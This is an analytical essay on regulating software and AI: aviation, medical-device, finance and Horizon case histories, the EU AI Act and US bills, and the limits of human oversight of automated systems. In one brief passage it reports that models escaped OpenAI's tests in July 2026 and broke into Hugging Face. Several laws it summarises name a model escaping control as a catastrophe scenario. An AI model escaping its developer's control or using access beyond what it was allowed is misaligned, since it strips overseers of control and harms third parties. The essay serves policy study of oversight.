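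The FAA still depends on delegating some of its work to manufacturers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a mistake that Downer considers far more basic than the obscure failures behind most mechanical accidents. The FAA put more inspectors into Boeing's factories and capped production. By September 2025 it was again letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a task it had taken back after the earlier MAX crashes.

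### Medicine: the Therac-25 and what followed

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays needed about a hundred times as much beam current, which was safe only if a turntable had first moved a metal target and filter into the beam's path. Earlier machines had physical interlocks that stopped the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks. Only eleven of the machines had been installed. Leveson's *Medical Devices* reports that they gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and that at least three died as a result.

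In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons, but the software did not apply the change to all its settings. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested an underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as usual, and the machine fired again. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and died five months later. AECL's engineer reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The company's safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

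In February 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL had proposed a set of repairs, but an FDA official wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore insisted on a physical interlock for the turntable as well as corrections to the code. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong, whatever the software is doing. The older Therac-20 shows the value of hardware protection. Leveson and Turner report that it had the same software error that caused the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and it injured nobody.

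The rules on reporting accidents had done little to help. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*, manufacturers had been required to report deaths and serious injuries since December 1984, six months before the first overdose. Yet the physicist at Tyler says AECL denied knowing of any earlier overexposure. In 1990 Congress extended the requirement to hospitals. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* found that manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in 1991–94 as in the previous four years, but that the FDA did not systematically follow them up, so the system gave no early warning of dangerous devices.

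The 1990 law also let the FDA regulate how companies design devices, not only how they manufacture them. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) attributes about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989 to design faults. In a separate study of recalls involving software, the figure was over 90 per cent, generally because the maker had not validated the program before production. The rule requires each manufacturer to set and follow its own design procedures, so here too the regulator leaves much of the technical judgement to the company.

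Devices that use AI usually reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial on patients. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available at the time of clearance for only 505 of 903 AI devices.

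*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices against the FDA's recall database. Sixty had been recalled, a total of 182 times, including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

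A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. The link with missing evidence is also less certain than that ratio suggests. By another count, 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024, and those without information on clinical studies were recalled more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Recalls are also hard to interpret, because a high number may mean that companies are selling poor devices or that they are finding and correcting faults. Neither count measures how many patients were harmed. Still, the early timing of the recalls suggests that clearance misses faults that soon appear in ordinary use.

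### Finance: limits while the program runs

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, Knight had installed code for a new kind of customer order, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old trading function that Knight had not used for years, and the new orders reused the signal that switched it on. The old function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. When staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, those servers began to do the same.

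A developer following DO-178C would have had to remove the old function or show that nothing could activate it. Financial regulators do not inspect code in that much detail. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. Knight's controls did not link the positions its router was building up to the firm's overall capital limit. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. A suitable rule existed before the accident, but nobody had checked that Knight's controls would work.

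American exchanges also use trading halts to protect the market. They stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. They pause a single share if its price moves too far from its recent average. These halts respond to prices, not to any one firm's positions, so they gave Knight little protection. Halts can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not value a fund while the shares inside it were paused, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

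The effect of the limits is hard to measure because the orders they block seldom become public. In one public case, in London in May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a program that began selling it in pieces. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order. The controls and the cancellation together kept sales to about a third of 1 per cent of the order entered, but a single hard limit could have stopped the whole order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

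### Horizon: a law that presumed the software worked

The regimes described so far require someone to show that software is safe. By contrast, when evidence comes from a computer, English criminal courts presume that the computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, treated these shortfalls as theft or false accounting by the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and some of them went to prison. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the system had contained many bugs, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn about 900 convictions,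 according to Flinders, in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. After that, courts presumed that it was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In practice, a defendant had to find evidence of a fault in a system whose records and engineers the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

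Sources disagree about how far the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted it in a case against a subpostmaster, though others say it effectively reversed the burden of proof. The old rule, section 69, required proof that a computer was working properly, but it was still in force when Patricia Owen, who used an earlier Post Office program called Capture, was convicted of theft in 1998. Forensic investigators later concluded that there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture had caused shortfalls. Requiring such proof gives little protection if courts accept a routine assurance from the computer's owner.

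In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing section 69 back (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March they proposed abolishing the presumption and admitting challenged computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a ministerial letter describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. The sponsors withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules.

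Those rules will probably be narrower. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. The concern is real, because breathalysers, phone records and shop tills produce evidence all the time. The committee approved draft changes to encourage compliance with existing hearsay law, for ministers to discuss with the peers. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which took effect in October, did not change the rules on hearsay and left the presumption in place.

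### The case for simple rules

In their August 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that complex systems need simple rules. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that the frisbee stays at a roughly constant angle in its view, without calculating the effects of wind and spin. Haldane and Madouros thought regulators were attempting the equivalent of that calculation.

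Their main example was capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The first international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, made in Basel in 1988, was 30 pages long. The third, in 2010, was 616 pages long. By then large banks could use their own models to decide how risky each asset was and how much capital it needed, which meant estimating thousands of quantities from a few decades of data that included few crises. A rule with that many adjustable numbers can fit past data closely and still predict the next crisis badly, because it has also fitted coincidences in the data.

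Haldane and Madouros compared about a hundred of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, just before the financial crisis. The risk-weighted capital ratio, which relies on detailed risk calculations, did not differ significantly between the banks that later failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and ignores risk, was about 1.2 percentage points higher among the survivors. This is good evidence that the detail added little in that crisis, but it comes from one crisis and a small group of banks. Most of those banks were also not managing their business around the leverage ratio at the time, so the result may not hold for banks that do.

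Critics replied that banks can easily game simple rules. If a bank must hold the same capital against a safe government bond and a speculative loan, it has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan. American banks had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, and they moved assets into separate companies where the ratio did not count them. Haldane and Madouros answered that banks also game complicated rules, by adjusting their own models, and that supervisors find this harder to detect. The Basel regulators kept both kinds of rule, with a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop. Economists at the European Central Bank and the Bank of England later found that banks constrained by the leverage ratio took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset this.

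The Therac-25's beam shut-off and a broker's capital limit are simple rules that cap the damage without anyone having to predict how the program will go wrong. Gaming becomes a concern when a rule is aimed at a company, which, unlike the Therac-25's software, may try to get round it. Regulators let airlines move pilots between versions of an aircraft without simulator training if the differences are small enough. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed that training. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing how powerful the program had become. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

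## What do today's laws require of AI systems, and do they assume too simple a picture of risk?

The FAA, the FDA and the SEC each regulate software within one industry. Since 2024, legislators have also written laws about AI itself, regardless of which industry uses it. The European Union has the broadest of these laws but has postponed that law's strictest requirements until at least December 2027. In the United States, a few states regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

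### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. At the highest level it bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It permits high-risk systems but places heavy duties on their makers. Companies that offer chatbots and other limited-risk systems must tell people they are dealing with AI. Makers of all other systems have almost no duties under the Act.

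A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a surgical robot. The maker of a high-risk system must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them, keep technical records, and make sure people can oversee the system. Before sale, the maker must show that the system meets these requirements, though for most listed purposes the maker can do the assessment itself. After sale, the maker must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

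These high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for purposes on the list and 2 August 2028 for products. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. A system already on sale by the relevant date stays exempt, including new copies, until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives makers a reason to avoid large changes, including those that would make a system safer.

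Some critics object to the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed this problem.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the July amendments did not change the timetable for the general-purpose model duties.

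The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It also supervises most systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, take a system off the market, and charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys an order. National authorities supervise most other systems. Their powers date from August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority.

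### Security reports and product liability

Two other European laws apply to software whether or not it contains AI. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. An incident can qualify without an attacker if it makes important functions unavailable, so CrowdStrike's faulty update might have counted. The Act's rules on product design take effect in December 2027.

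The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software is a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Someone injured by a defective program can claim compensation from the maker without showing that the maker was careless. A program is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

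The claimant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a link is likely, the court must presume it and the maker must disprove it. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases faced nearly the opposite rule, because English criminal courts presumed that the computer was right.

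### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes. As enacted, it covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must address the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists the ways this could happen, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.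 Developers do not need the state's approval before releasing a model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to test models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The government's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months.

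Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

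Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of those rules as uncertain because government is divided. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the executive can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company with little justification, because no specific law limits it.

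The table sorts the main duties by how they work.

| Mechanism | European Union | American states | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Assessment before sale, often by the maker, for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | None | Licence (MONITOR); government tests (SAFE) |
| Process duties | Documentation for general-purpose models (now); risk management for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Safety frameworks (California, now); audits (Illinois, 2028) | Evaluations (all three bills) |
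| Incident reporting | Security incidents and the largest models (now); high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Critical incidents (California, now) | Reports of major incidents (Anthropic's draft) |
| Power to block | AI Office and national authorities (now) | None in California's law | Regulator (all three bills); court order (Anthropic's draft) |
| Liability | Software as a product (from 9 December 2026) | Ordinary negligence and product law | Unintended actions of models (SAFE) |

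### A failure in a hospital

Suppose a small company sells a hospital an AI agent that books scans. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. The hospital instructs it to keep the scanners busy and postpone routine scans when urgent ones come in. The hospital's records system marks every follow-up scan as routine until a specialist confirms it is urgent, and the specialists are weeks behind. The agent postpones one patient's scan five times. Each decision is reasonable given the record, but the patient waits four months, and by then a tumour has spread. This is complexity risk, because the harm comes from the combination of a booking rule, a default setting and a backlog that were each tolerable alone.

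It is unclear whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes ranking emergency patients but not booking scans. It may also cover assigning work to staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes task allocation among the listed uses, but the Act limits this to allocation based on workers' behaviour or personal traits.

If the agent is part of a regulated medical device, its status depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Union's July amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as "service efficiency" and automation, but the next paragraph of the law includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The booking agent arguably fits both descriptions. Its maker has to decide which applies before selling it, when nobody has been hurt and the agent looks like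 an office tool. After the injury, a regulator could reasonably decide the other way.

Whether the agent is high-risk makes little practical difference in December 2026. The duties for high-risk systems have not started, and they may never apply to a version already on sale. If the agent is not high-risk, the maker's main duty is to ensure that patients who deal with it know it is an AI. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require anyone to report the injury either, because the product's security did not fail.

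The patient could sue under the new liability rules if the agent reached the market after 9 December. The maker would reply that the agent followed its instructions and that the hospital's records were wrong. But the court would ask what safety people are entitled to expect, and it might find an agent defective if it can postpone a scan five times without alerting anyone. The patient might also sue the hospital for negligence, but either claim depends on the patient finding out why the scan was late.

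California's SB 53 would not apply to the small company, and one injured patient is far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. The FDA would probably have no role, because since 2016 federal law has not counted software for hospital administration, expressly including appointment schedules, as a medical device. The patient would have to rely on an ordinary lawsuit. If the SAFE AI Act were law, the model's developer might also be liable, but it is debatable whether postponing a scan on the hospital's instructions is an "unintended action". Liability is the only one of the five mechanisms that clearly applies to this failure in either the United States or Europe.

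### Can legislators list the harms in advance?

Risk tiers depend on legislators knowing which uses are dangerous. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that they often cannot know, because harm arises from how a system interacts with the institutions around it. Companies also respond to the tiers, which changes where the harm occurs.

In Paz's example, a regulator tries to prevent discrimination by requiring audits and human oversight for high-risk hiring systems. An employer responds by dividing its system into a filter, a recommendation tool, a human decision and a later review, each of which falls below the high-risk threshold. The audits examine the parts separately and miss discrimination that arises from their combination, while the human mostly approves what the filter lets through. Smaller companies that cannot afford such arrangements leave the market. The regulator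 sees high compliance and concludes that the rule is working.

The example is invented, and Paz does not measure how often this happens. The AI Act would also make the manoeuvre harder than Paz suggests. It exempts some systems that do only preparatory work for a listed purpose, but not if they profile people, as most hiring filters do. A maker that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

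In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a similar objection to the Act's rules for the largest models, which define systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". They argue that this definition largely ignores failures that spread unpredictably between connected systems. For example, an AI fault at a water plant could also cut off cooling to the data centres running the AI.

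A lawyer might answer that a harm can be foreseeable even when its cause is not. In 1963 Britain's highest court held an employer responsible for a boy's burns after its workmen left a paraffin lamp unattended and it exploded. Burns of some kind were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the makers of the booking agent could foresee dangerous delays without foreseeing the backlog that caused one. European courts have yet to decide how far this reasoning applies to the AI Act, and it would not cover a kind of harm that nobody had imagined.

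The Act's list of bans, which had eight entries in 2024, has already proved incomplete. In July 2026, legislators added apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect on 2 December. Such apps had existed since at least 2019, so legislators had left out a known harm, which is a simpler failure than the one Paz describes. They corrected it, but this took more than two years.

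Paz proposes that regulators map whole decision processes, simulate how companies might respond to a rule before adopting it, treat each rule as provisional, and measure results as well as compliance. In the hospital case, a regulator that tracked how long suspected cancer patients waited for scans could have noticed the problem even if no one had predicted its cause.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early and on a large scale, adapt their rules as conditions change, and step in on weaker evidence. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information. If a failure spreads from system to system, the harm from waiting multiplies, while the burden of an early precaution, such as an extra safeguard after worrying interim test results, usually grows only linearly. Regulators who act on weak evidence will sometimes restrict harmless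 systems, so Kolt and colleagues put most weight on how closely a system is connected to others. A booking agent used in a thousand hospitals might justify early intervention even if the same agent in one hospital hardly would.

The AI Act has some of the flexibility they want, because the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law. They note that the Act does not specify what information should prompt a change, but they think such open-ended powers may work better than detailed triggers. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to fixed dates in 2027 and 2028, which is the opposite of what they recommend on timing.

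### Reporting and liability without a list

A law can require people to report harms or compensate for them without predicting what those harms will be. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or disruption of critical infrastructure. The liability directive's test is whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Both tests would cover the delayed scan, even though nobody foresaw how the delay would happen.

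The reporting duties still depend on lists of systems and harms. The AI Act requires reports only from makers of high-risk systems and of the largest models, so wrongly leaving a system out of these categories also removes its maker's duty to report. SB 53 defines critical incidents largely in terms of the catastrophes it names. A broader law could require a report whenever any AI system contributes to a death or serious injury. Regulators would then have to act on the reports, which the FDA often failed to do with medical device reports.

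Liability law has a gap that matters particularly for complex software. Under the directive, a maker can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. A failure too rare to appear in any practical test might qualify for this defence. The booking agent's maker would have a weak case, because a trial run with the hospital's real records could have revealed the problem.

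Compensation also depends on someone being able to pay it. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds work after a chemical plant explodes, but that nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards. For harms on that scale, it calls for licensing, independent tests before deployment and the legal power to halt a dangerous activity. The argument is sound for the largest disasters, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for software whose worst failure an insurer could cover.

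### Regulating uses or regulating models

The strongest case against general AI laws is that they regulate a technology when they should regulate a problem. With knives, for example, the law punishes stabbing people but does not restrict manufacture. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that agencies such as the FAA and the FDA each regulate software according to the dangers of their own field, and that nobody regulates software as a whole. Arkoudas thinks AI should be treated the same way, and that the EU's risk tiers do not solve the problem because they apply the same general levels to every industry.

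Arkoudas also warns that rules can cost more than they are worth, citing research that found controls on money laundering cost over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover from criminals. But those controls target a problem rather than a technology, which is the approach Arkoudas prefers, so the example suggests that this approach can fail badly too.

The 2024 article relies partly on the claim that ordinary software errors had done far more damage than AI. The CrowdStrike outage that year supports this claim. AI has since caused more serious incidents, but Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that those disclosed by leading laboratories had involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

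Sector rules are harder to apply when a model does harm before anyone has put it to a particular use. The models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No sector regulator was responsible for them, because they were not yet part of a product in any sector. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes further dangers inside a developer. Staff often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, and a malicious employee could misuse these versions. Models also now write much of the code used to build their successors.

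*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The laws differ on this. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send summaries to the state. The SAFE AI Act would require government tests before a company could use a new model internally.

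Governments can regulate models without licensing them. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that any single licensing body could understand the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology, and worries that it would concentrate too much power. Ball still opposes leaving AI unregulated, and proposes that private organisations do much of the checking of developers' safety claims.

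A committee paper from the California State Assembly suggests why legislators might want both approaches. It distinguishes frontier models from simpler systems that make predictions for a narrow purpose, such as hiring, and can repeat the biases in their historical data. Employment regulators are well placed to deal with a biased hiring tool, but they would have had no reason to inspect the models that broke into Hugging Face. The booking agent combines both kinds. It runs on a general-purpose model, but it failed because of one hospital's records and backlog, so its developer could not have found the problem by testing the model alone.

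## Can people oversee a system they do not fully understand?

If the hospital had asked a clerk to approve every change its booking agent made, the clerk would have seen one postponement at a time, each for a scan that the records listed as routine, and would probably have approved all five. Legislators and companies still rely on human oversight because a person may notice a failure that no rule or test covers. Overseers include operators, who check a program's outputs while it runs, and inspectors from outside the company, who examine the program and the people who make it.

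### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what automation leaves for people to do in process plants and cockpits. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves the plant smoothly to a new level with a few small actions. An operator who has spent months watching a screen is likely to overshoot, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an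 operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Programmers who review a model's code today are in a similar position to those first supervisors, since most of them learned by writing their own.

Watching for faults is no easier. Experiments going back to 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

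Oversight is also difficult when the computer is better at the task than the operator, who cannot repeat its calculations in time and so can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task", and added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at dealing with failures.

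### Experiments on people who check AI output

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error, following wrong advice and missing problems because the machine did not flag them.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

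| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases when the advice was wrong. But the study did not test a real product, and the researchers chose how often the advice would fail, so this result does not predict error rates in a hospital.

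A military experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much lower rates. Members of the American public and West Point cadets each made an identification, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of cases (143 times), and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 times). This order may explain part of the difference from the radiologists, since people who have to decide before they see the AI's answer rely on it less, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The experiment also measured only how often people followed wrong advice, not how often they overlooked something the AI had failed to mention.

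Deciding first means doing the whole task, which removes much of the saving that automation was supposed to bring. Extra work also discouraged people from correcting errors in a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. Participants with a favourable view of AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions too. Employers who want errors reported should therefore make reporting one as quick as approving the output.

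Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not detect the bias used experts on realistic tasks, and the evidence was much weaker in the studies where such experts did show it. Training also seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of more advanced trainees in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, though with so few people the true effect could be much smaller.

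A trial in real clinics supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot. This is only limited evidence that doctors would catch a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation that did include wrong advice, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate than they were with no AI.

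Having an AI explain its reasons helps people oversee it when checking an answer is easier than working it out. A lawyer, for example, needs only a few minutes to look up a case that a model cites. But explanations can also make people trust wrong answers more, and a doctor who reads a fluent justification for a diagnosis may have no quick way to test it.

### Ten times the output, one reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 outputs a day, 10 of which contain errors. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches six of the 10 cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

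The company then raises output to 10,000 a day without hiring anyone. At the same error rate, the model now makes 100 errors a day. If the reviewer reads a random tenth of the outputs as carefully as before, they again catch six errors and miss 94. The error rate after review is 0.94 per cent, hardly better than with no review, although the company can still say that it has a human reviewer. To get back to four missed errors a day, the model would have to make errors about 23 times less often. The reviewer would then encounter an error only about once every two or three days, which makes it harder to stay alert.

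The reviewer could instead skim everything, which would catch obvious errors but miss many that take careful reading to find. A better option is to choose which outputs to read. If a filter could pick out a tenth of the outputs that contained half of the errors, the reviewer would catch 30 errors and miss 70. But engineers build such filters from the failures they already know about, so a filter will probably miss an error that nobody foresaw.

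### Rules that require a human overseer

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a court buys a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. If critics object that the scores are unreliable, the court can answer that a judge makes the final decision. But if the judge usually follows the score, the court has deflected the criticism without improving the program. When something goes wrong, the judge takes the blame, while the people who chose and sold the program largely escape it.

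Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the case. The value of an oversight rule depends largely on what would happen without it. If the agency would use the program anyway, a reviewer who catches six errors in ten is clearly better than none. If people accept the program only because they were promised review, the rule leads to the four errors the reviewer misses.

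Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement will apply when the Act's other postponed duties do. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and degree of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

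Article 14 also names automation bias and says that overseers must be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy if the causes are lack of time and the effort of checking. The article does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require the maker to measure it. Regulators could add such requirements without changing the law's basic approach, for instance by having companies plant known errors among real outputs and count how many their reviewers find. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company would therefore have to keep the planted errors rare.

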